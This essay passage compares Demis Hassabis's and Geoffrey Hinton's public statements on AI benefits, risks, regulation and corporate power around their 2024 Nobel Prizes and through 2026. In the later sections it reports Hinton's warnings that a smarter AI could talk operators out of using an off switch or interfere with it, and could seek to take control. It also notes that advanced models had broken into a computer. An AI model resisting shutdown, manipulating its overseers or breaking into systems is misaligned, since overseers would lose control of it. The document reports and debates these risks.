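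Hassabis denied having given up the ban in exchange for Google's computing power. He told Perrigo that the world had become "a much more dangerous place" over the previous decade and that people could no longer take the victory of democratic values for granted. This is a reasonable argument for letting democratic countries use AI in their armed forces, but a much weaker one for dropping a pledge, because people make pledges partly to bind themselves when circumstances change. It is also hard to reconcile with his warning in Paris, about a week after the new principles came out, that competition between nations makes AI less safe, since democracies would have to compete to stay ahead.

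In London, Hassabis spoke of "bad actors" as though it were clear who they were. Criminals and terrorists are easy to identify as bad actors, but with military customers, Google has to decide which governments count as good ones, and it earns money from those it approves.

### The prize and Google's power

Parmy Olson, the Bloomberg columnist whose warning about concentrated power The Star republished, also objected that the prize gives Google prestige and risks obscuring concerns about AI itself. Google was facing antitrust cases at the time, and two Nobel Prizes linked to its scientists would help it present its services as good for society, even though the chemistry prize honoured only a small part of the company's work. Olson pointed out that Google earned close to 80 per cent of its revenue from advertising, and that only about two dozen of DeepMind's roughly 1,500 employees were running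 the protein project when it reached its 2020 milestone.

Hassabis's best answer is that DeepMind put all of AlphaFold 2's predicted structures in a free public database. He told the Stanford audience that they would have been hugely valuable as a trade secret, but that DeepMind had trained the system on public data, so giving the results back was "obviously the right thing to do". By then he counted three million users, and he described work with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, which develops treatments for illnesses that drug companies ignore because the patients are poor. He also said it would be wrong for only a few people, companies or nations to benefit from AI.

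This is a strong reply for AlphaFold 2, since a company that cared only about money would probably have kept the structures to itself. It is weaker for AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE, which are harder for outsiders to obtain. Perrigo noted that Google has duties to its shareholders and cannot profitably keep giving away expensive tools. Hassabis said at Stanford that the benefits of AI must reach everyone and asked how that would happen, but he offered no mechanism.

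Olson was also writing about power, which free access to protein structures does not address. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described how the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another that September. Their endorsements were probably good for safety, but also showed how much depends on a few executives. Regulation could make this worse. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported critics' fears that a complex certification process would favour Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through it. Hassabis's plan partly addresses this by exempting models below the frontier and giving independent experts a majority on the board. But a start-up would face the full process as soon as its models were good enough to compete with Google's.

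## How Hinton's remarks that week compare

Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and John Hopfield of Princeton University won the physics prize for early neural networks that borrowed ideas from physics. In 1982 Hopfield designed a network that stores patterns and can rebuild one from a damaged copy by settling into a low-energy state, much as a folding protein does. According to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton wins Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024), Hinton used this network as the basis for the Boltzmann machine, which learns the typical features of a kind of data from examples and can then generate similar data.

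In a 2025 podcast interview, One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, Hinton said he left Google in 2023 because he was 75, could no longer program well and wanted to retire. He called the usual news account, that he left to speak freely about AI's dangers, "a myth". His wish to talk about those dangers at a particular meeting affected only the exact date he left.

### Hinton's remarks on 8 October

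Hinton spoke to the Academy's reporters by telephone in the middle of the night from what he called a cheap hotel in California. He said AI's influence would be "comparable with the Industrial Revolution", except that machines would exceed people in intellect instead of physical strength. He expected large gains in health care and productivity, but he also worried about "the threat of these things getting out of control". According to ABC News' *Pioneers in artificial intelligence win the Nobel Prize in physics*, he added that he put most of his questions to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and found it "a not very good expert" on almost everything.

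Hinton went further in a telephone interview with the Nobel Prize's website. When the interviewer asked what would allay his fears, he said everybody knows that the remedy for climate change is to stop burning carbon, and only the political will is missing, but he had no "simple recipe" for AI. He said people had the next few years to work out whether they could deal with the threat of AI taking over. He added that governments could help by forcing big companies to spend far more on safety research, so that firms like OpenAI could not put it "on the back burner" (Nobel Prize's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024)).

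The interviewer also asked about the Asilomar conferences, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in the 1970s. Hinton thought they were a good model but expected AI to be much harder to restrain, because it has many more practical uses.

At the University of Toronto's press conference, held online later that day, Hinton urged many of the best young researchers to work on AI safety. He wanted governments to make large companies provide the computing power for it, according to the university's *In his words* (2024). He also said he was "particularly proud" that one of his students had fired Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The student, Ilya Sutskever, was one of the board members who dismissed Altman in November 2023. Sutskever soon regretted it, and Altman was back within days. Asked to explain the remark, Hinton said Altman had turned out to be "much less concerned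 with safety than with profits", according to Hetzner's *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he's proud* (2024).

Hinton talked about the misuse of AI as well as AI taking over. The Jersey Evening Post (2024) reported that he warned of cyberattacks, fake videos and political interference.

### A comparison with Hassabis

The table sets Hinton's remarks of 8 October beside those reported from Hassabis's London press conference the next day.

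| | Hassabis | Hinton |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefits | Faster science, better lives for billions of people | Higher productivity, better health care |
| Main danger | Misuse by "bad actors" | AI that people cannot control |
| How soon | No date; perhaps when AI reaches "human level" | Within 20 years, in the view of "quite a few good researchers" |
| Remedy | Research on the risks | Research on safety |
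| Who must act | "We" | Governments, by compelling large companies |
| Position | Head of Google DeepMind | Retired from Google |

Hassabis and Hinton were closest on the remedy. Hassabis said that people needed to start research on the risks "in a really big way", The Independent reported, and Hinton asked for much the same thing. Unlike Hassabis, Hinton also said who should pay for the research and who should make them pay.

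The row on danger makes the gap between Hassabis and Hinton look wider than it was, because Hassabis had named loss of control as one of his two main worries that August. In May 2023 he and Hinton had both signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Hinton also did not expect powerful AI sooner than Hassabis did. Two months after the prize, he guessed that there was a 50 per cent chance of AI smarter than people arriving in five to 20 years, then changed the range to four to 19 because the guess was a year old (Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024)). Hassabis had already said he would not be surprised by AGI within ten years. The two forecasts are roughly compatible, since AI that outthinks people is a higher bar than AI that matches them.

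### Stockholm in December

The best occasion for comparing Hinton and Hassabis is the Stockholm press conference on 7 December, where they appeared together. Hinton said that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the smartest people, might arrive in five to 20 years, and that humanity might have to "worry seriously about how we stay in control". He felt no guilt about his research and would do it again, but wished he had thought about safety earlier, according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). Asia Business Daily (2024) reported that Hassabis agreed with Hinton's views and said that people must take the risks very seriously. Hassabis also repeated his hope that AI would help with disease, energy and the climate.

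Hassabis and Hinton both talked about regulation. *Nobel laureates urge strong AI regulation*, an AFP report published by GMA News, says they insisted on strong rules, but the quotations are weaker than the headline. Hassabis called AI "a very important technology to regulate" and asked for "fast and nimble regulations" that build on existing rules for health care and transport. He had taken the same position in August. Hinton's quoted remarks, about weapons that choose their own targets, were more a complaint than a proposal. "There isn't going to be any regulation there," he said, because the big arms suppliers are in a race and European rules exempt military uses of AI. The reports have no similar remark from Hassabis, whose company two months later dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

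In his speech at the Nobel banquet on 10 December, Hinton set out his whole view in three paragraphs. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing "short-term profits"* printed them in full from the Nobel Foundation's text. He began by describing the physics and chemistry prizes as recognition of the same new form of AI. He said this AI would raise productivity in almost every industry, which would be wonderful for humanity if people shared the gains equally.

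He then turned to the short-term risks, saying that AI already fed people content that made them indignant and helped authoritarian governments with surveillance and criminals with phishing. It might soon help create "terrible new viruses" as well as the weapons he had discussed three days earlier. The last paragraph was about "digital beings" more intelligent than people. Hinton said there was now evidence that companies driven by short-term profits would not put safety first, and he called for urgent research on how to stop such beings from wanting to take control.

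Hassabis could have given most of the speech, as he has also talked about viruses, loss of control and sharing the benefits. He probably would not have included the sentence about profits.

### Why the two sounded different

Commercial interest is the obvious explanation, and Hinton has given the best argument for it. His boss at Google had offered to let him stay, work on safety and say what he liked. Hinton told One Decision that he refused because nobody can take a company's money without being influenced by its interests: "Inevitably, you'll do self censorship." He thought many people in big companies played down the risks in public. But in the same answer he named Hassabis as someone who "really does understand about the risks" and wanted to do something about them.

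Hassabis discussed loss of control on his own company's podcast, so commercial interest probably did not keep him quiet about it. Its influence is easier to see in what he asked for. In October 2024 Hinton wanted governments to force companies to spend money, and Hassabis, who ran one of those companies, did not. Hinton had retired, but he was not entirely neutral either. The company he criticised by name was OpenAI, Google's rival, and he has spoken well of how Google treated him.

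The questions also mattered, though reports of the London press conference mostly omit them. Reporters already knew that Hinton had left Google to warn about AI, and the Nobel interviewer raised his fears before he did, whereas Hassabis had come to talk about proteins. When both men faced the same reporters in Stockholm, Hassabis sounded much more like Hinton, which suggests that the occasion explains much of the contrast in October. It can't explain all of it, because Hinton brought up Altman's firing unprompted, barely a minute into his remarks.

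The prize-winning work seems a poor guide to what a laureate says about risk. Hassabis and Hinton may each have simply been describing the work that won him the prize, since AlphaFold 2 is a specialised tool with clear medical uses, whereas Hinton's research led to the language models that might one day outthink people. However, Hopfield, who shared Hinton's prize, sounded much like Hassabis, who called AI a "dual-purpose technology". Hopfield compared AI to work on viruses and nuclear energy, which can help or harm society. Yet he had also signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, according to Future of Life Institute's *FLI statement on Nobel Prize winners* (2024).

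Hinton and Hassabis also disagreed on some points. Hinton has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Hassabis gave no figure in London, but on the podcast he had placed himself between people like Hinton and those who saw no risk. Their clearest disagreement was over the open release of models' parameters, also called weights. Hinton said in December 2024 that it was "crazy" for companies to release the weights of large models, because one person could then retrain a model to design a virus. Hassabis thought open release was still fine for the models of that time.

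They also had different expectations about control. Hassabis has put some hope in technical methods such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, as TIME reported from a summit in April 2025. Hinton doubted that such methods could keep a more intelligent system under control. The only good example he knew of a less intelligent creature controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, and he said it had taken a lot of evolution to produce that. Still, he was less certain of disaster than his reputation suggests. He said people were crazy if they thought either that it would all be fine or that a takeover was inevitable.

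The evidence best supports the view that the speakers disagreed moderately about how likely people are to keep control of AI. They seemed to disagree about whether the danger exists because they spoke on different occasions. Commercial interest probably explains why only Hinton talked about compelling companies to act.

### Hinton's views in 2025 and 2026

Hinton's worries grew as AI systems started to act on their own. In April 2025 he told CBS that AI had developed even faster than he expected and that agents were more dangerous than chatbots "because they can do things in the world", according to PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* (2025).

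By that July, Hinton saw no chance of stopping AI's development, because it has too many good uses. He also thought an arms-control treaty would fail, since inspectors would need access to every country's servers. He thought an off switch wouldn't work for long either, because a system cleverer than its operators could talk them out of using it or interfere with it. He compared AI to a tiger cub, which makes a fine pet only if its owner can be sure it won't want to kill anyone when it grows up. His remaining hope was to make AI benevolent, though he admitted that nobody knew how.

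Hinton expected countries to cooperate on preventing an AI takeover even if they competed on everything else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to prevent nuclear war, because no government wants AI to take over, whichever country builds it. That spring, Hassabis had also said that regulation in "only one small part of the world" was not much use.

In August 2025 Hinton suggested giving AI "maternal instincts", so that it would want to protect people. This turns his example of the baby and the mother into a research goal. One advantage is that people would not have to outwit a more intelligent system. But developers would have to get it right before the system became too powerful to correct, and they would need a way to tell real care from a convincing imitation. The tests for deception that Hassabis wants would address the second problem.

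That October Hinton signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Hassabis had not signed it when it came out. Three months earlier Hinton had said that nobody could stop AI, so signing was odd unless he thought a ban on the most extreme systems was more achievable, or just worth demanding. He had told One Decision that politicians needed public pressure to stand up to technology companies, and a statement like this is one way to apply it.

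Hinton also talked more about jobs. His niece answered letters for a health service, and AI had cut the time she needed for each from 25 minutes to five. He thought people could use five times as much health care, but employers in many other fields would need fewer workers. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* that in September 2025 Hinton blamed the capitalist system for this, not AI itself.

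At a conference in New York in May 2026, Hinton argued that competition between companies would produce AI that was not "nice" to people, much as competition between bands had made early humans hostile to outsiders. Hassabis also blames competition, but his prisoner's dilemma is about labs skimping on safety, not about the character of the systems they build, so both could be right.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that language models are "interactive fiction" trained to predict what real beings would say, not beings themselves. Lichtenberg thought much of the urgency would disappear if Marcus was right. That seems too generous to Marcus, because a system can break into a computer whether or not it experiences anything, and advanced models had done so by that August.

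According to *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence* (Williams, 2026), Hinton predicted in November 2026 that AI might cause a large accident within a year, such as a temporary failure of financial systems or electricity grids. He said he was not a catastrophist and that AI could still lead to a wonderful future, but also that people might have been "better off never developing it", a phrase TechRadar used in its headline. In Stockholm he had said only that he wished he had thought about safety earlier. The kind of accident he predicted would need neither a malicious user nor an AI smarter than people, so it could happen well before the takeover he had warned about in 2024.
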